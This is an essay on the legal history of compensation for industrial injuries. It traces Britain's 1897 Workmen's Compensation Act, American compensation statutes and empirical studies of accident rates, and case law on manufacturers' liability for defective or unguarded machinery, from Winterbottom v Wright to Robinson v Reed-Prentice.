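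H. H. Asquith, the Home Secretary, wanted his Employers' Liability Bill of 1893 to abolish common employment and stop employers from making workers sign away their right to sue. Joseph Chamberlain, the MP for West Birmingham, replied with an amendment, recorded in Hansard, declaring that no change in the law would be "final or satisfactory" unless it compensated workers for all injuries they suffered in the ordinary course of their employment and had not caused themselves.

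Under Asquith's plan, Ann could have sued Holt for Pickup's carelessness in leaving the wheels uncovered. But she would still have needed a lawyer, witnesses willing to testify against their employer, and an answer to any claim that she had been careless too. The plan would not have helped a worker hurt by a flaw that nobody could have found.

The Bill failed over its ban on workers signing away their right to sue. The Lords wanted to exempt existing insurance agreements from the ban if two-thirds of the workers later approved them (Hansard).

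Chamberlain joined the cabinet when the Conservatives and their Liberal Unionist allies took office in 1895. By May 1897 his side had two strong objections to the rival plan to abolish employers' defences, and a speaker in Hansard summarised them. The first was that employers facing heavy liability would use every means to fight claims, especially by alleging contributory negligence. The second was that the plan would not cover the great majority of accidents. Fixed compensation avoided much of this, and employers could estimate and insure against its cost, whereas the rival plan exposed them to full damages.

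The main argument against Chamberlain's principle was that insurance would make employers careless about safety. Hansard records that Lionel Holland, an MP, listed it among the objections on 18 May 1897. An employer who pays the same premium whatever happens does have less reason to buy a guard. But an employer can insure against damages too, so the argument supported charging dangerous factories higher premiums more than it supported keeping lawsuits.

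Parliament passed the Workmen's Compensation Act that year. Contemporaries found it "astonishing", according to *Joseph Chamberlain and Workmen's Compensation* (1950), because industry had great influence in the parties that imposed the cost on it. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, whom Munsell quotes, thought compensation had become a matter "not of contract, but of status". Judges since Shaw had treated a worker's acceptance of risk as part of the bargain for wages. The Act gave a worker a right to compensation because of the kind of job he did, and his employer could not ordinarily contract out of it.

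### Who could claim under the 1897 Act

The Act took effect on 1 July 1898. The Fabian Society's *The Workmen's Compensation Act* (1899), a penny guide for workers, reprinted the Act and explained how to use it. The Act covered railways, factories, mines, quarries more than twenty feet deep, and engineering works such as docks and sewers. It also covered work on buildings over thirty feet high if the builders used scaffolding or powered machinery, or if the building was being demolished.

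The Act left out farm labourers, seamen, domestic servants, shop assistants and people in most small workshops. Parliament added agriculture in 1900 and most other employment in 1906. Clerks and apprentices qualified from the start if they worked in a covered place.

In a factory, the occupier, as the Factory Acts defined him, had to pay the compensation. If he contracted out part of his own business, he also had to compensate the contractor's workers, though he could recover the money from the contractor. This dealt with one of the problems described in the railway papers of 1846, because a worker's compensation no longer depended on whether a small contractor had any capital. The rule did not cover work merely incidental to the business, such as a builder's repairs to a factory.

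To claim under the 1897 Act, a worker had to have suffered "personal injury by accident arising out of and in the course of the employment", but he did not have to show that the machine was dangerous or that anyone had been careless. The House of Lords read "accident" broadly in *Fenton v Thorley* (1903), allowing a claim by a man who had ruptured himself trying to turn a wheel on a machine. But the Act did not cover illness that developed gradually, so a worker poisoned by white lead received nothing. Parliament added certain industrial diseases in 1906.

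The accident also had to be connected with the work. The Fabian guide described a railway ticket collector who had finished with the tickets and climbed onto the footboard of a moving train to speak to a young woman he knew. He slipped and died, and the Court of Appeal refused his family compensation because he was there for his own pleasure. The court also rejected a claim by a boy whose job at a pottery was to carry clay. He had tried to clean a moulding machine, which was the foreman's job, while the woman in charge of it was away.

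Ordinary carelessness no longer affected a worker's compensation, which he lost only if the injury was attributable to his own "serious and wilful misconduct". Even then, any workmates he had injured could claim. The pottery boy's case shows that an employer could still rely on a worker's disobedience without proving such misconduct, by arguing that the worker had been acting outside his job.

### Payments and disputes

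The Act fixed the payments by reference to earnings:

- If the worker died and had relatives who depended wholly on his wages, they received three years' earnings, with a minimum of £150 and a maximum of £300.
- Relatives who depended on him in part received a smaller sum, which the parties agreed or an arbitrator set.
- If he left no dependants, the employer paid only medical and funeral expenses, up to £10.
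- A worker unable to earn full wages received up to half his average weekly earnings, with a maximum of £1 a week. Payments began in the third week.

The scale gave employers more reason to prevent some accidents than others. The death of a man earning twenty-four shillings a week cost his employer £187 4s. if he had a dependent wife, but no more than £10 if he had no dependants. The waiting period also excluded many injuries. At one alkali works, 60 per cent of those injured over seventeen years would have received nothing because of it, according to a newspaper report that the Fabian Society cited.

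The worker first gave written notice of his name and address and the cause and date of the injury. He then had six months to claim. If he and the employer disagreed, a joint committee of the employer and workers, if one existed, could settle the dispute. Otherwise it went to an arbitrator or the county court judge. A trade union official could speak for the worker with permission, which saved the worker the cost of a lawyer. Either side could appeal on a point of law.

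The Act did not end litigation, but it narrowed the disputes. Employers and workers now argued about the limits of the scheme instead of who had been careless, for example by leaving a guard off. One family lost its claim because a plank tied to a ladder did not count as scaffolding. By November 1901 Bowstead's guide to the Workmen's Compensation Acts had separate notes on the meaning of "scaffolding", "wharf", "warehouse" and dependency, and on how near a factory an accident had to happen to be covered.

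The Act did not require employers to insure. If an insured employer went bankrupt, an injured worker had first claim on the insurance money, but if the bankrupt employer was uninsured, the worker might never be paid. In *Workmen's Compensation*, part of his 1942 report on social insurance, the social reformer William Beveridge found that most employers outside coal mining were still not required to insure, and that running costs took 45 per cent of premiums at some insurance companies. Mutual associations handled most of the business, and Beveridge did not treat such high costs as typical, but he thought compulsory social insurance would cost less to run.

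The Fabians had already proposed that the state pay injured workers and then recover the money from employers who had been negligent or broken the law. They thought it unjust to make an employer pay for an accident he could not have prevented, and expected him to pass the cost to his customers anyway. Chadwick had considered it an advantage that customers would bear the cost. If the price of coal includes compensation for injured miners, the people who buy coal pay for those injuries. Under the Fabian plan, taxpayers would have paid for injuries that were not the employer's fault, however little coal they used.

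### One lost arm in pounds

Suppose Tom earns twenty-four shillings a week in Holt's mill. In August 1898 he loses his right arm in a pair of cog-wheels. Holt has known for months that their cover is missing. Tom cannot work for twenty-six weeks, and then finds a job as a watchman at twelve shillings a week.

The fine is at most £100, and Tom may get none of it. If he receives some, the 1897 Act requires the arbitrator to take it into account when setting his compensation.

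Damages for breach of the fencing duty should cover the whole loss. Tom lost £31 4s. in wages in the first half-year and will lose the same amount every year after that. At 3 per cent interest, replacing that income for thirty years would take about £610. Full damages would therefore be about £640, before anything for pain. If he sued under the Employers' Liability Act 1880 instead, its cap of three years' earnings would limit him to £187 4s.

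Under the 1897 Act, Tom receives nothing for the first two weeks and then twelve shillings a week for the other twenty-four, which comes to £14 8s. The Fabian Society expected most workers in his position to get half the difference between their old and new wages after that. For Tom this is six shillings a week, or £15 12s. a year. Over thirty years these payments are worth about £305 at the same interest rate, so his total compensation is roughly £320, half the value of his lost earnings. After paying for six months, Holt can ask to replace the weekly payments with a lump sum.

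Tom could choose to sue instead because Holt's own negligence had caused the injury. The Act made this choice less risky by letting the court award him the compensation even if his lawsuit failed, less the costs the lawsuit had caused. Suppose those costs are £100. Tom would then end up with about £640 if he won and £220 if he lost, so suing would get him more on average than claiming compensation if his chance of winning was better than about one in four.

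Few workers were likely to see the choice this way. Tom would probably have had to live without the weekly payments while he waited for a verdict. The Fabian guide advised workers not to sue over an injury unless they earned at least £2 10s. a week, were likely to suffer for life and had an employer or foreman who was clearly to blame. That advice was sensible for claims under the 1880 Act, which capped damages, but the guide's summary of the common law left out the claim for breach of the fencing duty that Groves had won the year before. For a man in Tom's position, that claim could be worth twice as much as compensation.

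### The American bargain

American workers still depended on the common law in 1910. *Historical Development of Workmen's Compensation*, a 1973 chapter written for a US national commission, reports an estimate that no more than 15 per cent of injured employees ever recovered damages. Yet an estimated 70 per cent of injuries were related to working conditions or the employer's negligence. The gap was very wide, even though not all of those workers had a good claim, since conditions can be dangerous without anyone being negligent.

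Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, argues that the shift to compensation statutes came largely from the spread of factories. In his account, a new technology's effect on liability law depends on how many injuries it causes, how severe they are, how hard it is to prove who was responsible, and how useful the technology is to society. Factory machinery fits this account because it injured many people badly, they often could not prove fault, and the factories were useful enough that few people wanted to close them.

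New York passed a compulsory compensation law for dangerous trades in 1910. The state's highest court struck it down on 24 March 1911 in *Ives v South Buffalo Railway*, a claim by an injured railwayman. The judges accepted that the economic and moral arguments for compensation were strong, but held that forcing an employer to pay when he had done nothing wrong took his property without due process of law. The day after the ruling, a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory in Manhattan killed 146 people.

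Other states avoided this objection by letting employers choose whether to join. An employer who stayed out usually lost the defences of common employment, assumption of risk and contributory negligence, which made it easier for a jury to award full damages against him. American legislators used the threat of losing these defences to push employers into compensation, whereas Asquith had proposed a version of their removal as the whole reform.

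New York's voters amended the state constitution in 1913 to allow a compulsory compensation scheme, and the legislature then enacted one. The US Supreme Court upheld it in *New York Central Railroad v White* (1917), a case that began with a claim by a night watchman's widow over his death. The Court held that nobody had a right to keep the old rules of negligence unchanged. The new law also gave each side something in return for what it lost. The employer had to pay even when not at fault but no longer faced unlimited verdicts, and the worker gave up the chance of full damages for a smaller but much more certain payment. The Court left open whether a state could take away the right to sue without putting anything reasonable in its place.

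This exchange went further than the British one because, in most states, a worker covered by the scheme could no longer sue his employer for negligence. Under British law, Tom could choose between suing and claiming compensation. An American statute would therefore usually have denied him the larger sum, even though Holt had knowingly left the wheels open.

The benefit of the exchange is clearest when nobody can explain an accident. Munsell describes Cliford Smith, who was operating a drilling rig in Oklahoma in February 2010 when its auger tore off one of his arms and one of his legs. His nephew was working nearby but did not see how it happened. A negligence claim against Smith's employer might have failed for that reason alone. Smith applied for workers' compensation, which did not require proof of fault.

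Workers paid for part of this security. The economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor found in 1995 that wages fell in coal mining and lumber when states introduced compensation, while union members in the building trades lost less. Employers could therefore pass the cost back to workers, and not only on to customers as Chadwick had expected. Those workers were not necessarily worse off, because they had gained insurance that was hard to buy privately.

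### Whether accidents fell

American states introduced compensation at different times, mostly between 1911 and 1920, so economists can compare accidents under the old and new rules. In 1976, James Chelius compared deaths from machinery, excluding motor vehicles, in the early twentieth century. He measured each state's death rate against the national rate so that a general improvement in safety would not look like an effect of the law. A state's relative death rate tended to fall after it replaced negligence with compensation.

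Fishback (1987) found the opposite in coal mining. Across the main coal states in the first three decades of the twentieth century, fatal accident rates were higher under workers' compensation than under negligence liability.

The difference probably comes from who could prevent the accidents. A factory owner could cover a wheel, and the cover would protect even a careless worker. Coal miners worked in scattered underground rooms where a foreman might visit once a day. They often decided when to stop digging and prop up the roof, and mine-owners paid many of them by the ton, so a careful miner earned less. Compensation reduced the financial loss to a miner's family if he took a risk and was hurt. It also gave the mine-owner more reason to prevent accidents, but he might find it cheaper to pay for some of them than to hire enough foremen to watch every room.

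The death rate could have risen because thousands of miners checked the roof slightly less often, without any of them deciding to risk death for a payment to his widow. The comparison also cannot entirely separate the law's effect from that of other changes in the mines, such as new machinery, although Fishback tried to account for them.

In their 1990 book *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks*, Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi combined federal records of workplace deaths from the early 1980s with surveys of workers' jobs and pay. They found fewer deaths in places and jobs with higher benefits, and estimated that without workers' compensation the rate of fatal accidents at work would be as much as a third higher.

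That effect is large, but it measures something different from the earlier studies. Chelius and Fishback compared compensation with negligence liability, while Moore and Viscusi used differences among states that all paid benefits to estimate what would happen if benefits disappeared. A state that abolished compensation would probably let workers sue again, and employers' fear of damages would prevent some of those extra deaths.

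By the 1980s, insurers adjusted a large firm's premium according to its own accident record, while a small firm paid a rate based mostly on its industry. A large firm could therefore save much more by preventing accidents than a small one could. John Ruser found in 1985 that higher benefits increased reported injuries less in large firms than in small ones. This suggests that Lionel Holland's opponents in 1897 were right to worry about insurance, but that its effect on safety depended on how insurers set premiums.

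Ruser's result also shows why studies of injuries can find the opposite of studies of deaths. Better benefits give a worker with a sore back more reason to report it and to stay at home until it heals. Bruce Meyer, Viscusi and David Durbin measured the effect on time off work in 1995, using Kentucky's 1980 increase in its maximum weekly benefit from $131 to $217. Better-paid workers, the only ones who gained from the increase, stayed off work about a fifth longer after an injury, while lower-paid workers did not. Some of the extra time may have been unnecessary, but some workers may previously have gone back before they had recovered. An increase in claims or days off therefore does not prove that the work has become more dangerous.

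Texas is the closest modern test of the plan that lost in the 1890s, because private employers there can still opt out of the compensation scheme. Workers at companies that opt out may sue for negligence, and those companies cannot use the old defences. Alison Morantz studied fifteen large companies that had left the Texas scheme but operated under compensation in other states. In 2016 she reported that serious claims, those involving lost wages, were about a third less common in Texas.

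The fear of lawsuits may have made these companies more careful. But most of them also ran private benefit plans that set strict conditions, such as very short deadlines for reporting an injury, and excluded some kinds of harm that the state schemes covered. The figures therefore omit injured workers who missed the deadline. Deaths would be a better measure because they are hard to overlook, but they are too rare for a comparison among fifteen companies to show much.

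## When the maker of the machine became liable

The fencing Acts of 1844 to 1901 put the duty to fence machinery on the factory occupier, not on the machine's maker. An engineering firm could lawfully sell a loom with every cog-wheel exposed, and only an occupier who ran it unfenced in a factory broke the fencing law.

Making the buyer rather than the maker responsible for fencing made sense for mill-gearing, because the danger of a shaft depended on its height and on who worked beneath it, and the firm that forged it controlled neither. This reason was weaker for a loom or a press, which had its gears in the same place in every mill. The maker could have fitted a cover to each machine as he built it, but the Acts required every buyer to arrange his own. Under the old notice procedure, machine-makers sat as arbitrators and decided whether a machine needed a fence, though makers had no duty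 to sell machines with fences.

The occupier's duty to fence machinery could still influence what makers built, but only if occupiers took the duty seriously enough to pay more for a machine that came with a guard. An injured worker could rarely hold the maker liable, because under the rule of privity a maker owed his duties under a contract of sale only to the buyer.

### A coachman without a contract

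The leading case on privity, the Court of Exchequer's *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), was about a mail coach. Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it safe. Atkinson and his partners had a separate contract to provide horses and drivers, and they hired Winterbottom as a driver. On 8 August 1840 the coach broke down on the way from Cheshire to Holyhead because of hidden defects. Winterbottom was thrown from his seat and lamed for life, and he sued Wright.

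Wright's barrister, Byles, warned that if the driver could sue, so could everyone hurt in the recent railway accident at Versailles, who would all go after the maker of the broken axle. He also used *Priestley v Fowler*, then less than five years old. A gentleman's coachman could not sue his master when a carriage broke down, Byles said, so it would be odd if he could sue the coachmaker. (As a judge twenty years later, Byles was much more sympathetic to injured workers.)

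Lord Abinger, who had decided *Priestley*, ruled for Wright. He feared "an infinity of actions" by passengers and even passers-by. Baron Alderson said that if the court went one step beyond the parties to the contract, it would have no reason not to go fifty. He thought Winterbottom could have avoided the hardship by making himself a party to the contract, but a hired driver was unlikely to be able to do that.

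Abinger's better argument was that liability would be unfair to a contractor like Wright, who might satisfy his customer and settle his accounts, only for a stranger to reopen the whole matter. But the court could have stopped short of fifty steps by limiting the claim to people whom the supplier was bound to expect on the coach. Winterbottom's barrister had pointed out that a coach necessarily has a coachman, so Wright must have known that an unsound coach would endanger its driver.

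Together with the rules on employers, privity could leave an injured worker with nobody to sue. Suppose a badly cast wheel had burst in Holt's mill and a piece had struck Ann, who lost the use of her hand. If Holt had bought the wheel from a reputable firm and had no reason to suspect a defect, he had not been negligent. Holt could sue the firm under his contract for the loss of the wheel, but Ann could not sue it for her injury because she had no contract with it.

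### Wheels, boilers and threshing machines

American courts adopted the rule and applied it to industrial machinery, but they made an exception for things like poison. In *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), a dealer had labelled a jar of belladonna as dandelion, and the woman who took it recovered damages from him although she had bought it from somebody else. People injured by defective machines therefore tried to show that the machines belonged in the same class as poison.

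Jeremiah Loop's family sued the makers of a defective balance wheel in *Loop v. Litchfield*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 1870. The makers had sold the wheel, used on a circular saw, to a man named Collister, who took it after they pointed out its defects. Five years later, his neighbour Loop was using the saw when the wheel flew apart and killed him. A jury found that the makers had been negligent, but the court held that they owed Loop nothing. Judge Hunt reasoned that poison, gunpowder and loaded rifles were dangerous by nature, while an iron wheel was no more so than "the common chair in which we sit".

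Since 1844, by contrast, British law had required every fly-wheel connected directly to an engine to be fenced. But Hunt had other reasons for his decision. The wheel had lasted five years, the buyer had known about the defects, and there was evidence that Loop had known too.

*Losee v. Clute* (1873), the New York Court of Appeals' boiler case, had none of these features. The evidence suggested that the makers had built the boiler badly and of poor iron, knowing that it would stand close to houses and shops. It exploded about three months after the Saratoga Paper Company began using it and damaged Losee's property. Losee also offered evidence that the boiler had passed through a house and killed two people, but the trial judge thought this irrelevant. The makers won because the company had tested and accepted the boiler, and the court thought all responsibility then lay with the company.

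Ending the maker's responsibility at the buyer's test is reasonable if the test can find the defect, but a boiler made of poor iron might pass on the first day and burst in the third month. The rule also made Losee depend on the skill of a paper company, even though the makers had chosen the iron.

By 1903 American judges were describing the rule as settled, with exceptions. In *Huset v. J. I. Case Threshing Mach. Co.* (1903), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit listed more than twenty things over which people had sued without success, including a leaky lamp, a side saddle, the hoisting rope of an elevator and the cylinder of another threshing machine. Judge Sanborn's main justifications were that a maker could not ordinarily foresee injury to anyone except the buyer, and that makers needed some fixed limit on their liability because careless and ignorant people were using complicated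 machines hundreds of miles away.

Huset was a farm worker, not the buyer. According to *Lynch v. International Harvester Co. of America* (1932), the company sold the threshing machine on 25 August 1901 to J. H. Pifer, who started it the next day. The men running it had to walk on a cover above its spinning cylinder. Huset alleged that the cover was too weak to bear any weight, and that the company knew this and concealed it.

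The court let his claim go ahead under one of three exceptions that it recognised:

- A maker or seller was liable to anyone hurt by a negligent and imminently dangerous act in preparing something meant to preserve, destroy or affect human life, such as medicine.
- An owner was liable if he invited someone to use a defective appliance on his own premises.
- A seller was liable if he knew that an article was imminently dangerous and did not warn the buyer.

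Huset's case fell under the last exception because he had alleged that the company knew the cover was too weak. Sanborn thought the company had probably not known, and if so, Huset would lose at trial. The exception also discouraged makers from looking for defects, because a firm that found a weak cover had to tell the buyer or risk a lawsuit, but could usually rely on the privity rule if it had never tested.

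### A duty that did not come from the contract

The New York Court of Appeals abandoned this approach in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer, and he was thrown out of it when a wooden wheel crumbled. The dissenting judge, Willard Bartlett, noted that the car was going only eight miles an hour. Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company, which had supplied it with 80,000 wheels without a known defect of this kind. But a reasonable inspection could have found the flaw, and Buick had not made one.

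Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a maker had to take care if its product was reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when made negligently, and if the maker knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it again. Buick met both conditions. Its car could go fifty miles an hour and had seats for three people, and Buick had sold it to a dealer for resale. Strict privity would have limited Buick's duty to the dealer, who was almost certain not to use the car.

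Cardozo insisted that he was applying an old principle to new things. He relied on *Devlin v Smith* (1882), in which a contractor who built a scaffold for a master painter was liable when it injured the painter's workmen. A scaffold is not made to hurt anyone, so the exception could not be confined to poisons and guns. He distinguished *Loop* because the buyer had chosen to risk using a cheap wheel, *Losee* because the company had tested the boiler, and *Winterbottom* because Wright had not made the mail coach. He disagreed with Sanborn about what makers could foresee.

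*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), an article about New York's intermediate courts, calls the decision a "startling abandonment" of privity. Cardozo described the New York cases after 1882 fairly, but he made the earlier ones look more consistent with his principle than they were. Hunt had explicitly said that a bursting wheel was not a dangerous instrument, though he could easily have foreseen that someone other than the owner might be standing beside a wheel on a circular saw.

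The new duty still had limits. MacPherson had to prove that Buick was careless, and Cardozo left open whether he could have sued the wheel company. A buyer's own tests might still protect the maker of an industrial machine. Cardozo also did not address machines that were soundly built but had no guard.

Britain followed in 1932 with the House of Lords' decision in *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson*. Mrs Donoghue said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposed snail. A friend had bought it for her, so she had no contract to sue on. By three votes to two, the House held that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care if she could prove these facts. Lord Atkin, in the majority, said people must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable injury to their "neighbour", meaning anyone so closely affected by their acts that they ought to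 have that person in mind.

Lord Buckmaster dissented. He thought that judges could apply the common law to new conditions but could not add to it just because one claim deserved to succeed, and he repeated Alderson's warning about the fifty steps. Atkin answered that *Winterbottom* had decided much less than people supposed. Scottish Law Reports' *Lord Atkin Page 6* shows that he read the coachman's claim as alleging only that Wright had broken his contract. Baron Rolfe's 1842 judgment supports this reading, since Rolfe said that the duty arose solely from the contract. But Abinger's remarks went further, as Atkin admitted, and courts had followed them for ninety years.

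### British sellers and the fencing Acts

Five years later, Parliament also regulated makers through the sale of their machines. Section 17 of the Factories Act 1937 made it an offence to sell or hire out a new power-driven machine for use in a British factory unless certain parts were protected. Bolts, keys and set-screws on a revolving shaft had to be sunk into it or guarded, because a projecting screw could catch a sleeve. Toothed gearing had to be completely encased, unless it needed frequent adjustment in motion or its position made it just as safe. The maximum fine was £100, which the Factories Act 1961 raised to £200.

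After 1937 a firm could no longer sell a new machine with an open cog-wheel like the one that crippled William Dodd's sister. But the section did not cover working parts, such as saw blades and rollers, unless a minister extended it by regulation. Machines built before the Act were exempt, and some factories ran them for decades.

The first part of section 17 set out the protection a machine must have but did not name the person who had to provide it. In *Uddin v. Associated Portland Cement Manufacturers Ltd* (1964), an unfenced shaft had injured a man in a part of the factory where he had no authority to be. The Queen's Bench Division had to consider whether the section bound his employer as well as the machine's manufacturer.

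In *Biddle v Truvox Engineering Co* (1952), an employer facing an injured worker's claim tried to recover part of the money from the firm that had sold the machine. The court held that a seller who broke section 17 could be fined but was not liable to the worker, so the firm did not have to contribute. This is hard to reconcile with *Groves v Lord Wimborne*, in which the Court of Appeal had held that a similar fine did not rule out damages. One difference is that a worker hurt by open gearing already had a claim against the occupier, so a ruling for the seller did not leave him without a remedy.

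After *Donoghue* in 1932, a worker could also sue a maker for negligence. Davie, who lost his case against his employer, New Merton Board Mills, in 1959, had been hammering a drift, a tapered metal bar, when a piece flew into his eye. The makers were liable to him because they had hardened the metal too much, even though his employer was not liable.

Davie had a maker to sue, but the rule was much harder on workers whose tools came from bankrupt, foreign or unidentifiable firms. The Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969 dealt with this by treating the maker's fault as the employer's own negligence. A worker had to prove that a defect in equipment supplied for the employer's business had caused the injury, and that the defect was at least partly the fault of someone else, whom he did not have to identify. The employer could then try to recover the money from the maker.

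The employer was usually better placed to do this, since he had chosen the supplier and kept the invoice. Another Act of 1969 required most employers to insure against injury claims, so the money to pay the worker was also more likely to be available.

### Liability for the defect itself

For Christmas in 1955, William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a power tool that could work as a saw, drill or lathe. Two years later he was using it to turn a large piece of wood into a chalice when the wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts testified that the set-screws holding the machine together were inadequate, that ordinary vibration had let part of the lathe move away from the wood, and that there were better ways to fasten the parts. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer.

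The manufacturer replied that, under contract law, Greenman had complained too late. He had relied partly on promises in its brochure, and a California statute required a buyer to give prompt notice when a seller broke such a promise, but he had waited ten and a half months. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), Judge Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California held that the notice rule was meant for dealings between merchants and did not apply to an injured person who had never dealt with the manufacturer.

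That was enough to uphold the verdict, but Traynor also held that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort, meaning independently of any contract, when it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect in the product injures someone. He wrote that manufacturers should bear the cost of these injuries because the injured people were "powerless to protect themselves". He reasoned that Greenman's rights should not depend on whether he had read the brochure or who had paid for the tool.

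Courts had already been moving this way by stretching the law of sales. They let people recover damages for bad food, and later for bottles, tyres and hair dye, on the theory that the maker's promise passed to the eventual user. Traynor held the maker liable without relying on this fictional promise. The change mattered most to people who could show that a product was defective but not how the maker had been careless. Greenman himself could probably have won in negligence.

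British fencing law, after *Nicholls*, would not have covered Greenman's accident, because it was the wood that hit him. Traynor asked whether a defect had made the tool unsafe for its intended use, so it did not matter whether the injury came from touching the machine or from something it threw. But a claimant still had to prove a defect, and Traynor described Greenman as unaware of the one in his tool, so someone hurt by a machine that plainly had no guard had a harder case.

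A 1985 European Community directive made producers strictly liable for harm caused by products that were less safe than people were entitled to expect. The injured person had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence. An importer into the Community was liable as if it had made the product, so a victim did not have to sue a manufacturer outside the Community. In most member states, a producer could avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Britain implemented the directive in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and the European Union agreed a replacement directive in 2024.

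### Who has to fit the guard

None of this settled whether a maker had to guard a machine that worked well without a guard. American courts faced the question more often than British ones because workers' compensation in the United States usually barred claims against the employer. A worker who wanted full damages had to sue someone else, often the maker.

Antonio Campo was helping with the onion harvest on his son's farm in November 1945. As he tipped a crate into a machine that cut the tops off onions, its steel rollers caught his hands, and surgeons had to amputate both. The rollers had no guard, and to stop them someone had to shift a gear on a tractor about fifteen feet away. In *Campo v. Scofield* (1950), Judge Stanley Fuld of the New York Court of Appeals dismissed Campo's claim against the makers because anyone could see the danger. Under this ruling, a maker had to deal with hidden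 defects but had no duty to protect people from an obvious hazard, such as an axe or an aeroplane's propeller.

Fuld thought that only the legislature could require guards. He pointed out that Wisconsin had passed a law requiring safety devices on corn shredders, while New York had placed the duty to guard machines on employers, and only for certain machines in factories. New York's law did not cover Campo, who was on a farm, yet Fuld treated its narrow scope as a reason not to impose a duty on the makers either.

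In 1912 the same court had abandoned *Knisley*, its rule that workers accepted obvious dangers. Under *Campo* it kept a very similar rule for makers. This rule was in one way harsher on the injured person, because a maker could win if the danger was plain to people in general, whereas an employer had to show that the worker knew of it.

The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this way of thinking in *Bexiga v. Havir Mfg. Corp.* (1972), a case about a punch press. John Bexiga, an eighteen-year-old high school student, worked nights at a factory in Rahway. On 11 June 1966 the foreman moved him to a ten-ton press he had never used. He had to place each metal disc on the die by hand, then press a pedal to bring down a ram that punched two holes in it. He had done this about 270 times in forty minutes when a disc went in crooked. He reached back to straighten it as his foot went down on the pedal,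 and the ram crushed his hand.

The manufacturer, Havir, had shipped the press with a guard on the fly-wheel but nothing to keep hands away from the ram. Bexiga's expert, an engineer named Andrew Gass, said Havir could have fitted two buttons, spaced so that the operator had to use both hands to start the ram. Makers already put these on large presses. Gass admitted that by custom the buyers of small presses were supposed to add their own safety devices, but said they "almost never" did.

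A lower court had found for Havir, reasoning that it could assume the factory owner would guard the press because a statute required him to. A law meant to protect workers had become a defence for the maker. The assumption that the owner would comply was also a poor one if Gass was right about what buyers did.

The Supreme Court held that Bexiga was entitled to have his case heard. It thought the public interest required manufacturers to bear the duty of installing safety devices where feasible. *Torts* (Ginsberg, 1972) likewise described the decision as making manufacturers responsible for "feasible" devices on unreasonably dangerous machinery. Feasibility limited this duty, since a gate that suited small discs would have been in the way if a factory used the same press on a four-foot pipe. The two buttons suited any job the press normally did.

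Havir had also blamed Bexiga for putting his hand under the ram while pressing the pedal. The court said a safety device was supposed to guard against exactly that. It would make no sense to require the device and then excuse its absence when someone had the accident it would have prevented.

New York took longer to abandon the *Campo* rule. Its Court of Appeals still used the rule in 1975 to dismiss a claim over a hay unloader with exposed machinery, but gave it up a year later in *Micallef v. Miehle Co* (1976). Paul Micallef worked a printing press 150 feet long. On 22 January 1969, he saw that a speck of dirt was spoiling the pages and tried to wipe it off by holding a piece of plastic against the spinning plate. The rollers pulled in the plastic and his hand, and he could not reach the button to stop them.

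Micallef knew the risk, and his foreman had told him to be careful. But stopping the press would have meant losing at least three hours of printing, so everyone in the trade cleaned the plate while the press was running. The maker's engineers had watched them do it. An expert testified that three kinds of guard would have protected Micallef's hand without interfering with the cleaning, and that two of them had been available for more than thirty years.

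Judge Lawrence Cooke held that a maker must design a machine to avoid unreasonable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. A jury should weigh the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the burden of preventing it. Suppose a guard costs $400, and an unguarded press has a one-in-a-hundred chance of crushing a hand during its working life. If the injury would cost the victim $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000, so a careful maker would fit the guard. If the guard would stop the press from doing half its jobs, a careful maker might reasonably leave it off.

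An obvious danger still mattered under Cooke's rule, but only in deciding whether the worker had taken reasonable care for his own safety. Micallef got a new trial rather than an immediate award. The first jury had heard no evidence of what the guards would have cost.

### Guards that the employer altered

Makers who did fit guards then had to worry about customers altering them. Reed-Prentice had sold Plastic Jewel a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate. Plastic Jewel found that the gate did not suit its work and cut a six-by-fourteen-inch hole in it. The machine later injured Gerald Robinson, who was seventeen, through the hole.

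According to Quimbee's brief on *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, Reed-Prentice's customer, Plastic Jewel, had asked for a gate that would meet its needs, and Reed-Prentice confirmed in a letter that it knew about the alterations. Robinson's expert said that Reed-Prentice could have supplied a suitable gate cheaply. The jury put 40 per cent of the blame on Reed-Prentice and 60 per cent on Plastic Jewel.

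In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals relieved the maker of its share of the liability. It held that a manufacturer is not liable, in negligence or strict liability, when somebody substantially alters the product after sale and the alteration causes the injury, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The New York Appellate Division later quoted those words in *Magee v. E. W. Bliss Co* (1986). Judge Fuchsberg dissented in *Robinson*, arguing that a company could be negligent in supplying a machine to a customer when it had strong reason to expect the misuse.

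Plastic Jewel had cut the hole and could have closed it any day, while Reed-Prentice could not police a machine it had sold, so the majority had a point about control. But customers usually have a reason for cutting through a guard, and only the maker may be able to design a guard that removes that reason. Four years earlier, the same court had told makers to plan for foreseeable misuse. On the expert's evidence, a better gate would have protected Robinson at low cost, but *Robinson* gave Reed-Prentice little incentive to provide one.

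Later decisions narrowed the rule. In 1986 the New York Court of Appeals let a claim proceed over a forklift truck whose maker had designed the overhead guard to be removable. In 2014 the same court let a claim proceed over a machine that dug post holes. Its owner had removed a plastic shield that years of use had damaged beyond repair, and a jury could decide whether the shield had been badly designed in the first place. The maker may be at fault for a guard that wears out long before the machine does, or that users have to remove to do ordinary work, even if somebody else removed it.

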